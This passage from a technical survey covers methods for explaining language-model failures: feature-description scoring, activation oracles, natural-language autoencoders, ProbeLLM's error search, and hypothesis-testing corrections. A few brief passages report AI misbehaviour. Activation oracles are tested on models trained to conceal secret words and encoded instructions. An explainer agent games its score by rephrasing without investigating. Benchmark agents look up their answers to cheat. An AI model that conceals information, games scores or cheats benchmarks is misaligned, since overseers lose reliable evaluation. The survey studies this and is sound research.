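| Wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Detection scores depended less on the choice of explainer than on the choice of texts. Fuzzing scores were unstable even when only the wording of the description changed, which suggests that they depend on phrasing as well as meaning. Averages showed little of this instability. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But when the researchers drew a new sample of texts, the ten features with the best simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict, or less.

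Part of this variation is legitimate, since a feature for program code should score differently on Wikipedia than on a collection of code. But scores also changed between the Pile and C4, which both consist of general web text, and they should not depend on a random draw. A weakness of the ICC is that it falls when all the features are about equally easy to describe, even if each score changes only a little. The study also used only one scoring model, Gemini Flash, and one layer per target.

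Researchers often use these scores to compare designs of sparse autoencoder, but for simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in scores and the design for less than 7 per cent. An average can still describe a large set of features, but a single score is a poor reason to pick one feature out of thousands as the cause of a failure. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend first repeating the scoring with new draws, with a minimum standard of an ICC of 0.5 and an overlap between the top features of at least twice what chance would give.

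### When a more careful description scores lower

Even a stable score could favour the wrong kind of description. In a project for the autumn 2025 round of the research programme SPAR, Parkhamchuk and Payne examined descriptions from Delphi, EleutherAI's widely used pipeline, for the first 50 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B. They judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, two were factually wrong, and three were hard to read. The other seven described the texts that activate the feature, although the feature was about what the model would write next.

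They then built an agent to do better. It could write texts to test its own hypotheses, look at weaker activations, and amplify a feature to see how the target's output changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the descriptions and scores for both Delphi and the agent. For comparison, human interpretability researchers wrote descriptions with similar tools. The table shows average scores on 27 features, including a third score based on embeddings.

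| Who wrote the description | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts had the best score on only one feature. For another feature, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent on detection, while the human description, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59 per cent. For a feature that predicts a word related to applications, the expert's description of this effect scored 55 per cent, while Delphi's description of the input texts scored 85.5 per cent.

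Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human descriptions are better and that the scoring model has trouble applying the qualifications in them. More than 98 per cent of a feature's activations are weaker than the top examples, and a description that covers these weaker activations is longer and harder to apply. The researchers also see weak evidence that many features have no clean one-sentence description, which would limit every method. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and some of the human descriptions may be wrong. One scored 30.5 per cent on detection, well below chance, though the researchers say it held up when they tested it by hand.

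The agent spent 45 attempts rephrasing one description to gain two percentage points, without investigating the feature any further. It rarely used its tool for amplifying features, because the results did not improve its score. Both Delphi and the agent scored lower than a simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one. Detection and fuzzing can filter out poor descriptions, but an explainer that optimises for these scores tends to write the descriptions that are easiest for the scoring model to apply.

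### Features that seem to track reasoning

Researchers often find features for a complex behaviour by comparing two sets of texts. To find features for reasoning, for example, they look for features that are more active on worked solutions than on ordinary web pages. But worked solutions also contain more phrases such as "Wait" and "Let's", so a feature found this way may respond to those phrases rather than to reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how often this happens.

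For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 features that differed most between the two sets, as measured by *Cohen's d*, the gap between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into texts without reasoning. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became more active, with a *d* of at least 0.2, which is a low threshold. In the 14 combinations reported in most detail, 23 to 66 per cent of the features passed 0.8, the usual threshold for a large effect.

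The features that did not react to inserted tokens went through a harder test. For each one, Gemini 3 Pro read the texts that activated it, proposed a description of what it detects, and then tried to build counterexamples. It wrote texts that fitted the description but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased texts that did contain reasoning. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it pushed the feature above 50% of its highest activation on the original examples, and a paraphrase counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that value. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

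Ma and colleagues tested 248 features in this way. Gemini classified none of them as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence for 236. Many of the features responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "I need to figure out", or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

This test is strict, because a capable model with ten attempts could find a few counterexamples even to a feature that tracked reasoning 95 per cent of the time. The model that searched for counterexamples also gave the verdict. The result is good evidence that no single feature in the sample detects only reasoning. It doesn't rule out that the features carry some information about reasoning, or that a model represents reasoning across many features, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

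A feature that is more active on questions the target model gets wrong may respond only to a word that is common in those questions. A quick first check is to add that word to questions the model gets right. If the feature becomes active and the answers stay right, the feature probably isn't the cause of the errors.

### Activation oracles

Two newer tools put activations into words without splitting them into features first. An *activation oracle* is a language model that receives activations from a target model and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) builds its oracles from copies of the targets. The question to the oracle contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the researchers add an activation from the target to the oracle's own. If *h* is the oracle's activation and *v* is the target's, the new value is *h* + |*h*| × *v*/|*v*|.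 The added part has the same length as *h*, so the oracle can handle target activations of any size.

The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples of three tasks. In the first, it answered questions about the instructions the target had received, such as what tone they asked for. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. The right answers to all three come from existing texts, so nobody has to know what an activation means to train the oracle.

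The main tests used target models that concealed information. In one, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another, the target followed an encoded instruction that it would not reveal, and the oracle identified the instruction in 59 per cent of cases, against 52 per cent. The researchers wrote two questions for each test and used the one that worked better on separate validation prompts. The oracles matched or beat the best other method on three of four tasks.

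Some of these improvements are large, but answers that are right one time in five need checking. The oracle has also not learned to express uncertainty, so it often guesses when it has little information. It may also reconstruct the target's input from the activations and answer from that text, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this makes oracles hard to evaluate.

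Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking about facts that were not in the input. They trained target models on details about invented people, then gave them a prompt containing only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. With the open models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without oracle training to about 14 per cent with it, and with Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35 per cent. So the oracles do extract some information that isn't in the text, though not much. They may be unnecessary for ordinary failures, since simple prompting already worked well in a small trial on detecting made-up facts.

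### Natural-language autoencoders

Unlike an oracle, which relies on someone asking the right question, Anthropic's *natural-language autoencoder*, from May 2026, describes an activation without being asked a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) make it from two copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. The researchers train the reconstructor to reduce the reconstruction error and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for text that reduces it.

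Nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable or true. To give the models a sensible start, the researchers first trained both on summaries, which Claude Opus 4.5 had written, of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalised changes that took the verbaliser too far from its starting point. They measure the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

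FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared distance from the average activation)

The reconstruction score is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The summaries alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised them to 0.6 to 0.8. Two models trained together might develop a private code, but when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, the reconstruction got only slightly worse.

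Anthropic used the method to investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began and presented the user as a non-native speaker of English. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They found the same kind of early references in four other conversations, each involving a different language. This led them to suspect training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data. Retraining the model without these examples would directly test whether they caused the failure.

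The researchers can also test a description by editing it. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a rule that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at one token of this rule. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then added the difference to Opus 4.6's own activation at that token. Odd answers were more common after this change than after a random one, which is evidence that the description captured something the model used.

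Individual statements in the descriptions are much less reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser produced false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and that training did not reduce this rate. One description of a text about Korean historical records included a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The team could check these claims only because they concern the input, which anyone can read. A claim that the model suspects a test or plans to mislead a grader cannot be checked against a text in this way. Researchers who tried using such tools to predict a target's behaviour found no improvement.

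## Searching for wrong answers and grouping them into patterns

A target model's answers are easier to check than descriptions of its activations, at least when the questions have known answers. One approach is to ask the target many questions, collect its wrong answers, and have an explainer describe what groups of them have in common. This is more general than MultiMon's search for confused inputs. ProbeLLM (Huang et al., ICML 2026) automates the process, including writing the questions.

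ProbeLLM starts from errors on an existing benchmark, generates new questions around them, and uses the results so far to choose where to search next. It needs new questions because a fixed benchmark may contain only one or two examples of a given fault, and a single wrong answer about a leap day, for example, could be a one-off mistake.

### A tree of test questions

ProbeLLM uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each node of the tree records a question, its reference answer, the target model's answer, and whether the target was wrong. To add a node, a language model called the generator writes a new question based on an existing one. The target answers it, and a judge compares the answer with the reference. In the main experiments, GPT-5.2 was both generator and judge.

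The search has a broad mode and a local mode, each with its own tree. In the local mode, the generator changes names, numbers or other details of a question to see whether the error comes back. If the scheduling assistant from the leap-day example miscounts the days from 20 February to 5 March 2024, the generator might try other dates. In the broad mode, a program groups all the questions so far by their embeddings and picks the most central question from each group. The generator then has to write a question on a topic that none of these covers, such as time zones.

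The main experiments allowed only 100 new questions per benchmark, so the search has to choose which node to build on. It gives each node a score:

score = *E*/*N* + β√(ln *N*ₚ / *N*)

*N* is the number of new questions that the search has generated from the node or its descendants, and *E* is the number of those that the target got wrong. *N*ₚ is the value of *N* for the node's parent, and β is a weight that the researchers choose. The first term is the observed failure rate. The second is an exploration bonus, which is large for nodes that the search has rarely tried. For example, if *N*ₚ is 20 and β is 1, two of the parent's child nodes might compare as follows.

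| Node | Wrong answers | Failure rate | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | √(ln 20 / 10) = 0.55 | 1.15 |
| B | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | √(ln 20 / 2) = 1.22 | 1.72 |

The search builds on B, although A has the higher failure rate, because two questions are too few to estimate B's failure rate reliably. If the target gets the next two questions under B right, B's score falls to 1.13. A's score is then 1.16, so the search goes back to A. The search uses the same rule to choose between the broad and local modes.

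The rule favours places where the target has already failed, so ProbeLLM's error rates don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. The size of a group of failures also depends partly on how often the search returned to that topic.

### Wrong reference answers

Suppose the generator writes a question about the number of days between 27 February and 2 March 1900, and gives 4 as the reference answer because it wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. The target correctly answers 3, and the judge records a failure. The node now appears to have a high failure rate, so the local mode generates more questions about February 1900, and the generator may repeat its mistake in each one. The explainer would then receive a group of false failures and describe a fault that the target doesn't have.

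To reduce this risk, Huang and colleagues use only questions with a definite answer and let the generator check its reference answers by running Python code for calculations and searching the web for facts. In the example above, a few lines of Python would have returned 3. If the code fails, the generator can retry up to three times before ProbeLLM discards the question.

Five annotators with a background in computer science checked samples of the results. They agreed with all the judge's verdicts and accepted 93.6 per cent of the reference answers. Errors in the other 6.4 per cent would affect the results more for a strong target, because it has fewer recorded failures. Suppose 64 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong and each produces a false failure, where a correct answer is marked wrong. Llama 3.1 8B got 80 per cent of its questions wrong on average, so 8 per cent of its 800 recorded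 failures would be false. GPT-oss-20b, which had the lowest average failure rate, got 37 per cent wrong, so 17 per cent of its failures would be false. These are upper estimates, because annotators may have been unsure about some correct answers, and a target sometimes makes the same mistake as the reference.

The choice of generator may also affect the number of false failures. GPT-5.2 got 32 per cent of the questions wrong when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the generator, and 46 per cent wrong when it was the older and weaker Llama 3.3 70B. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error rate rose from 31 to 56 per cent. Huang and colleagues take these results as evidence that ProbeLLM works with different generators. Llama may have written harder questions, but it may also have written more wrong reference answers.

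Even when the reference answer is correct, a target model's correct answer can be marked wrong if the question has more than one right answer. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) describes an ambiguous biomedical question for which the target's answer and the reference answer were each correct under a different reading. When asked to explain the "error", GPT-4o said the target had left out the term in the reference answer and didn't mention the ambiguity.

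### Grouping errors by what went wrong

Once the search has collected enough failures, ProbeLLM sorts them into groups. Embeddings of the questions alone would mostly group the failures by topic. Suppose the target model drops the minus sign from an energy change in one answer and from an overdrawn bank balance in another, and names the wrong product of a chemical reaction in a third. Question embeddings would probably group the first and third failures because both questions are about chemistry, even though the first and second are the same mistake.

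ProbeLLM therefore has GPT-5.2 describe how each wrong answer differs from the reference, then computes one embedding for the question and description combined. The descriptions of the two answers with missing minus signs now share a phrase such as "gives a positive number instead of a negative one", which brings their embeddings closer together. The topic still influences the embedding because the question is part of the text. One of the groups that Huang and colleagues highlight for GPT-5.2 is about hyperfine splitting, a topic in spectroscopy. That label identifies where the model fails but not how, although the team's own definition of a failure mode calls for both.

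The grouping algorithm, HDBSCAN, forms groups where many embeddings lie close together and leaves out isolated ones. It doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance. For the five targets with published figures, it left out between 32 and 51 per cent of the failures, so the final descriptions don't cover them. Some of these failures may be one-off errors, and others may belong to patterns the search didn't explore far enough.

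The groups also depend on the algorithm's settings. Huang and colleagues varied two settings and looked at pairs of failures that were grouped together under at least one combination. On average, these pairs shared a group in 55 to 82 per cent of the combinations, depending on the target. The team considers this stable, but at the lower end, pairs were separated in almost half of the combinations on average.

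### Showing the explainer nearby successes

The explainer receives a few typical failures from the centre of each group and some from its edge. Each edge failure comes with the most similar question that the target got right. In the leap-day example, a correct answer for 2023 next to a wrong one for 2024 would suggest that the problem is the leap day rather than the end of February in general.

Such a pair resembles a counterfactual edit but is less controlled. ProbeLLM picks the success with the closest embedding, so the two questions may differ in several ways, and the explainer has to infer which difference matters. For groups below a minimum size, the explainer receives all the failures and no successes. These groups have the least evidence, so an explainer is perhaps most likely to overgeneralise from them. None of the nine research questions in the ProbeLLM paper covers how much the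 successes or the error descriptions improve the results.

One published description, about database design questions, shows what the explainer can and can't learn from this evidence. In its example, a database for a public library, the target stored authors' names in a separate table but also kept them in the table of books, so someone could correct a name in one place and forget the other. The target also wrote validity rules that refer to other tables, which standard SQL, the usual database language, doesn't allow. Both mistakes are real and the explainer described them specifically, but it grouped them into one pattern even though they need different repairs. It also suggested that the root cause was copying from common templates, which nobody can tell from the answers alone.

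### Results on 12 models

Huang and colleagues tested 12 targets, starting from five benchmarks that cover academic knowledge, language understanding, short Python programs, common sense and popular misconceptions. The share of generated questions that a target got wrong ranged from 31 per cent, for GPT-oss-20b on language understanding, to 90 per cent, for Llama 3.1 8B on Python programs. Each question cost less than 10 cents on average, so the 500 questions for one target cost less than 50 dollars.

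The team compared ProbeLLM with two earlier methods, using Llama 3.1 8B as the target and GPT-5.2 as the generator. In AutoDetect, one language model infers weak topics from low-scoring answers and another writes harder questions about them. PAIR rewrites a prompt repeatedly until the target fails. The table shows the percentage of questions the target got wrong.

| Benchmark | AutoDetect | PAIR | ProbeLLM |
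|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 45% | 35% | 75% |
| MBPP (Python programs) | 46% | 38% | 90% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 67% | 46% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 38% | 44% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 56% | 40% | 78% |

The gap is large, but the methods had different aims and limits. PAIR is designed to get around a model's safety training, and Huang and colleagues include it only as a point of reference. They also stopped both earlier methods after about three rounds. ProbeLLM's error rate rose with search depth on four of the five benchmarks, so some of its lead may come from searching for longer.

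The failures ProbeLLM found also formed more groups than the failures on the original benchmarks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the benchmark failures formed two groups averaging 114 members, while those from ProbeLLM formed 11 groups averaging about 14. When the team mixed equal numbers of both kinds and grouped them again, few groups contained both. Huang and colleagues conclude that ProbeLLM finds patterns that the benchmarks miss. This is plausible, but the separation may also reflect style, since embeddings can pick up style and questions written by GPT-5.2 may differ in style from benchmark questions.

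To check the groups, annotators tried to find the odd one out in sets of five failures, four from one group and one from another. They succeeded 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. This is good evidence that the groups are coherent, although the annotators could have spotted the odd one by its topic as easily as by its error. They also rated the descriptions, which averaged 4.27 out of 5 for faithfulness to the evidence, 4.37 for specificity and 4.47 for usefulness.

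These ratings show that the descriptions fit the failures the annotators saw. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the descriptions also predict new failures, and a close fit is not enough to show that they do, as with the object detectors that Johnson and colleagues studied.

The failures themselves do seem useful for repairing models. The team trained two models on a mix of questions that ProbeLLM had found and questions the models already got right. The models then improved on other error-prone questions from the search and did about as well as before on the general benchmarks. The gains levelled off after 150 to 200 training examples. Because the training used the questions and not the descriptions, the results don't show whether the descriptions were right.

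In a separate comparison of model generations, the error rate fell from 75 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29 per cent for GPT-5.2, and the number of groups fell from 16 to 5. The number of groups may have fallen partly because, with a fixed number of questions, a better model produces fewer failures to group.

### Explaining each error before grouping

Other methods have a language model explain every error separately and then merge the explanations into a list. In *CLEAR*, by Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026), a judge briefly critiques and scores each answer. A language model then summarises the critiques of answers that scored below full marks, lists recurring problems, and links each critique to the problems it mentions. The judge can work without reference answers, so developers can use the tool on open-ended tasks such as technical support.

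A longer version of the paper, Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2025), includes several of these lists. When the open model Mixtral 8x7B solved school maths problems, the judge found calculation errors in 13.2 per cent of the answers and misread problems in 11.8 per cent. Developers could address the calculation errors, for example by giving the model a calculator. The list for technical support questions is less helpful. Its two most common problems are omitted details or steps, at 36.3 per cent, and a lack of specificity and completeness, at 31.2 per cent. These overlap heavily, and neither helps predict which questions the model will answer badly.

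Twelve AI practitioners and researchers who tried CLEAR rated it 4.25 out of 5 for saving time but 3.83 for trustworthiness, and some found the problems it listed vague. Without a reference answer, nothing prevents the judge's mistakes from being listed as faults of the target model. The model that writes the list is also given no critiques of fully successful answers, so it can't check whether a property of the failures is just as common among the successes.

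*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes ErrorMap, a method for finding where an answer first went wrong. An analyst model receives the question, the reference answer if there is one, the wrong answer, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution needs, checks the wrong answer against each item, and writes a short label for the first major error. A language model then reads the labels in batches, builds a set of categories, and assigns each label to one of them.

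In one example, a model had to find all positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* for which *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ = 2001. Its working contained all three orderings of 10, 10 and 1, but its final answer gave only one. The analyst labelled this "Incomplete solution set". On a benchmark, it would have counted as a failure at mathematics, although the model had done most of the mathematics correctly.

ErrorMap uses other models' correct answers to the same question to help show what went wrong. Unlike ProbeLLM, it doesn't use the target model's own correct answers to similar questions, which help show where the failure stops. Its labels therefore describe errors but not when they occur.

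The team applied ErrorMap to about 7,000 errors by 83 models on 35 datasets and produced ErrorAtlas, a list of 17 error categories. Missing required elements were the most common, at 15.6 per cent of errors, compared with 11.5 per cent for misinterpreted specifications and 9.1 per cent for logical errors. On three benchmarks known for hard reasoning, about 44 per cent of the errors had little to do with reasoning and were often slips in calculation or counting. This supports reading the answers instead of inferring the fault from the topic of the question.

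Some elements may be counted as missing because the reference answers are very detailed. For example, when someone asked what the drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient and described what the drug is for, but the reference answer also listed 13 inactive ingredients. Whether this omission counts as a failure depends on what the person wanted to know.

Most of the checks on ErrorMap relied on another language model, which accepted 91.1 per cent of the analyses of single errors. Other results suggest the labels are less stable. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the analyst model's prompt and compared 100 examples by hand, a quarter of the new labels named a different error. When they rebuilt the categories with a smaller model and half as many errors, they recovered only 52 per cent of the original categories. With the original model, a reworded prompt and a larger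 sample, they recovered 88 per cent.

Chirkova and colleagues compared this kind of analysis with human judgement. Annotators explained 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets and sorted them into groups. GPT-4o's explanation matched the human one in 66.3 per cent of cases, and the best of the nine models tested reached 68.7 per cent. GPT-4o's rate was 88.2 per cent on school maths but 19.0 per cent on questions from lifestyle forums. The annotators skipped outputs with several problems and those where the reference answer looked wrong, so ordinary errors may be harder to explain.

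Grouping the errors was much harder. The table shows how well several methods agreed with the human groups, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. GPT-4o made the synthetic data by rewording a set of known problems many times, so the task there was mostly to recognise paraphrases.

| Grouping method | Real errors | Synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, adding one error at a time | 0.14 | 0.73 |
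| GPT-4o, all errors in one prompt | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| *k*-means on embeddings | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| HDBSCAN on embeddings | 0.01 | 0.13 |

HDBSCAN, the algorithm that ProbeLLM uses, did no better than chance here on real errors. The comparison is imperfect because Chirkova and colleagues used older embeddings and had at most 40 errors per dataset. People can also reasonably sort the same errors in different ways. Still, a group can look coherent, as ProbeLLM's groups did to its annotators, even if a person would not have formed it. A count such as "12 errors of this type" therefore depends heavily on how the method grouped the errors.

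### Refining a description until it fits one group

*DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) checks each description against the data and has the explainer rewrite it if it fits badly. The method was tested on small models that sort texts into categories, such as news articles by subject. It groups the texts by their embeddings and selects the groups in which the classifier makes more errors than average. GPT-3.5 describes each group, and a second language model decides which texts inside and outside the group match the description. GPT-3.5 then uses the results to revise its description, for at most five rounds, until it matches more than 80 per cent of the texts inside the group and fewer than 20 per cent of those outside.

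These thresholds are less strict than they sound, because far more texts lie outside a group than inside it. If a group contains 50 of 1,500 articles, a description that barely passes could match 40 articles inside the group and 290 outside it, so only about one match in eight would come from the group.

DISCERN also fits its descriptions to the whole group rather than to the errors in it. It groups texts by content alone, and a group with many errors usually contains correct answers too. A description such as "articles about internet regulation" can pass the test without identifying what separates the wrong answers from the right ones. ProbeLLM addresses this difference by pairing failures with successes, but it doesn't check finished descriptions against the rest of the data.

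The descriptions helped people recognise the groups. In a study with 24 participants, those who read a description decided correctly whether a new text belonged to a group 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for those who saw example texts. Menon and Srivastava also used the descriptions to generate 1,000 extra training articles. These raised a news classifier's accuracy from 75.8 to 83.4 per cent, while articles that GPT-3.5 modelled directly on the examples raised it to 80.7 per cent. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote the descriptions, refining them barely improved them for news articles and made them slightly worse for a set of questions, so descriptions from a stronger model may need less refinement.

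### Fixed lists of failure types

All these methods let a language model invent the categories, which makes it hard to compare results between models or over time. A fixed list avoids this problem. MAST, one such list for AI agents, has 14 failure types in three categories: faults in the system's design, poor communication between agents, and poor checking of results. Its creators derived it from more than 1,600 traces.

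*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 traces of agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure types with Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3 with GPT-oss-120B. GPT-oss-120B lost track of the conversation history in 24 per cent of its traces, and Gemini never did. These comparisons are possible only because the researchers checked every trace against the same list of failure types.

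The team also labelled successful runs. More than 90 per cent of the model Kimi K2's successful runs contained repeated steps, which MAST counts as a failure type. Repetition is often sensible in this work, because an agent may need to measure something several times to see whether a repair has worked. Someone who had looked only at failed runs might have blamed repetition for the failures. Incorrect checking of results, by contrast, was 52 per cent more common in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones.

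The main weakness of a fixed list is that it leaves out types of failure that nobody anticipated. A model using MAST's list might label the agents that looked up their benchmark on Hugging Face as cases of "task derailment", which would hide the attempt to cheat, or it might not flag them at all. ErrorAtlas, which developers can also use as a fixed list, has an "Other" category for errors that fit nowhere else. An open-ended explainer could search this category for new types of error, but it would miss any that the labelling model had forced into another category.

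## Testing proposed patterns on data the explainer has not seen

A description that fits a set of collected errors may not fit new ones, so researchers show the explainer only part of the data and check its proposed descriptions on the rest. This procedure comes from two methods for describing how any two collections of text differ. To study failures, a researcher uses the inputs the target model got wrong as one collection and the inputs it got right as the other.

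### Proposing from a sample

For the 2022 method, known as D3, Zhong and colleagues could fit only five texts from each group into GPT-3's prompt. The groups often overlap, so five random texts from each might show no difference. The team therefore trained a small classifier to guess which group a text came from, and ranked the texts by the classifier's confidence. They drew ten random sets from the top 5 per cent, ten from the top 20 per cent and ten from all the texts, and had GPT-3 propose two differences for each set, giving 60 hypotheses in total.

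A validator then scored each hypothesis on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each group. It assessed whether the first text fitted the hypothesis better than the second, then repeated the comparison with the order reversed to cancel out any bias towards the first text. D3 returned the five hypotheses that best distinguished the groups.

Zhong and colleagues tried this on 54 pairs of text collections that people had already described. Without a validator, a smaller GPT-3 model with no special training came close to the human description for 4 pairs. With the validator, it did so for 17. Training the model to propose differences raised this to 33, and the largest GPT-3 model, trained in the same way, reached 41. In at least two of its 13 misses, its description was arguably better than the human one. In one, people had labelled the collections "subjective" and "objective", while D3 described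 them as film reviews and plot summaries, the sources the dataset's creators had used.

D5, the 2023 successor, separates the data more strictly. Zhong and colleagues split each collection in half, gave the system only the exploration half, and saved the validation half for a final check by human raters. D5 also tells the explainer what the user wants to know and shows it up to 25 texts from each group. It picks these texts so that no single word is much more common in one group, because the explainer might otherwise just report that word. It repeats this with new texts until it has 60 hypotheses.

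D5's validator, a language model trained on about 3,100 human ratings, reads one text at a time and marks whether the description holds for it. From these marks D5 calculates the description's *validity*:

validity = (share of group A for which the description holds) − (share of group B for which it holds)

Validity runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the description fits both groups equally often. In the invented leap-day test, 31 of the 35 wrong answers and 19 of the 65 right ones involved a leap day, so the validity is 31/35 − 19/65, or 0.59.

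As with DISCERN's thresholds, a description can score well and still produce many false alarms when failures are rare. A description that holds for 40 per cent of failures and 10 per cent of successes has a validity of 0.30, but if the target model fails on 2 per cent of inputs, the description matches 8 failures and 98 successes in every 1,000 inputs. A description can also have high validity without being informative. If group A contains the essays with the best marks, "achieves higher scores" has a validity of 1 by definition but doesn't describe the writing. Zhong and colleagues therefore rate relevance separately.

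### How many proposals survive

To measure how much the validator helps, the team built 300 pairs of small collections with a known difference. With GPT-4 as the explainer, D5 named that difference in 27 per cent of cases when it returned the proposal with the highest validity, and in 8 per cent when it returned a random proposal.

The team then ran D5 on 675 real problems, such as comparing the reviews of two airlines, and kept 3,296 descriptions. That is about 8 per cent of the proposals if D5 made 60 per problem, or about 4 per cent if it made another 60 for the reverse comparison.

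Having human raters check all 3,296 descriptions was too expensive, so Zhong and colleagues picked 21 by hand that looked likely to pass and paid crowdworkers about 1,500 dollars to check them on the validation half. Thirteen passed. Because of how the team chose the 21, the pass rate among the other 3,275 is probably lower.

One of the 13 describes a failure of a language model. GPT-3 Curie classified whether a statement supports or undermines a claim. The team took undermining statements that only one of two models had classified correctly. Those that Curie misclassified used positive or uplifting language more often, with a validity of 0.12. Curie may have treated "undermining" as meaning negative in tone.

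The table compares the validator's results with those of the human raters for four of the 13 descriptions.

| Description | Validity, human raters | Validity, validator |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions children or family | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Uses positive or uplifting language | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Mentions lack of legroom | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Uses vivid imagery and metaphors | 0.09 | 0.45 |

The validator's figure was higher than the human raters' for all 13, averaging 0.29 against 0.12. Its ranking was more useful, and its rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.71. The raters' answer scale may explain part of the gap, because they could answer "likely yes" or "neutral", which brings the two shares closer together. Selection probably widens the gap too, since D5 keeps the descriptions that its validator scores highly, including those it scores too highly.

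*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025) reverses the order of the steps. It first uses a sparse autoencoder to find features of the texts that predict the outcome, then has a language model describe them. On real datasets, its hypotheses predicted the outcome better than those of earlier methods.

### Correcting for the number of guesses

A *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the description really held equally often in both groups. If 60 such descriptions are tested at the usual threshold of 0.05, about three will pass by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent.

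The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 60 hypotheses, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05/60, or about 0.0008, which keeps the chance of any false findings to at most 5 per cent. But many real patterns will fail to meet such a strict threshold.

The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* accepts some false findings but limits their average share among the findings it keeps. For 60 hypotheses about the scheduling assistant, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank *k* a limit of *k* × 0.05/60. It then finds the largest p-value within its limit, and keeps the hypothesis with that p-value and all those ranked before it. Suppose the six smallest p-values are as follows, and all the others are above 0.05.

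| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 |
| 3 | 0.0028 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.0030 | 0.0008 | 0.0033 |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.0008 | 0.0042 |
| 6 | 0.0310 | 0.0008 | 0.0050 |

Without a correction, all six would count as findings. Bonferroni keeps two, and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps four. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the third, even though it is above its own limit, because the fourth is within its limit. Neither correction removes duplicates, so the number of surviving descriptions can overstate the number of patterns. D5, for example, sometimes returned the same complaint about rude staff in two wordings.

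Zhong and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the 21 hand-picked descriptions, with a target of 10 per cent false findings. D5 had never used the validation half of the data, so they had to correct for only 21 tests, not for the thousands of earlier proposals. They kept 13 descriptions, the weakest with a p-value of 0.070. The procedure's limit at rank 13 is 13 × 0.10/21, or 0.062, so a strict application would have kept 12.

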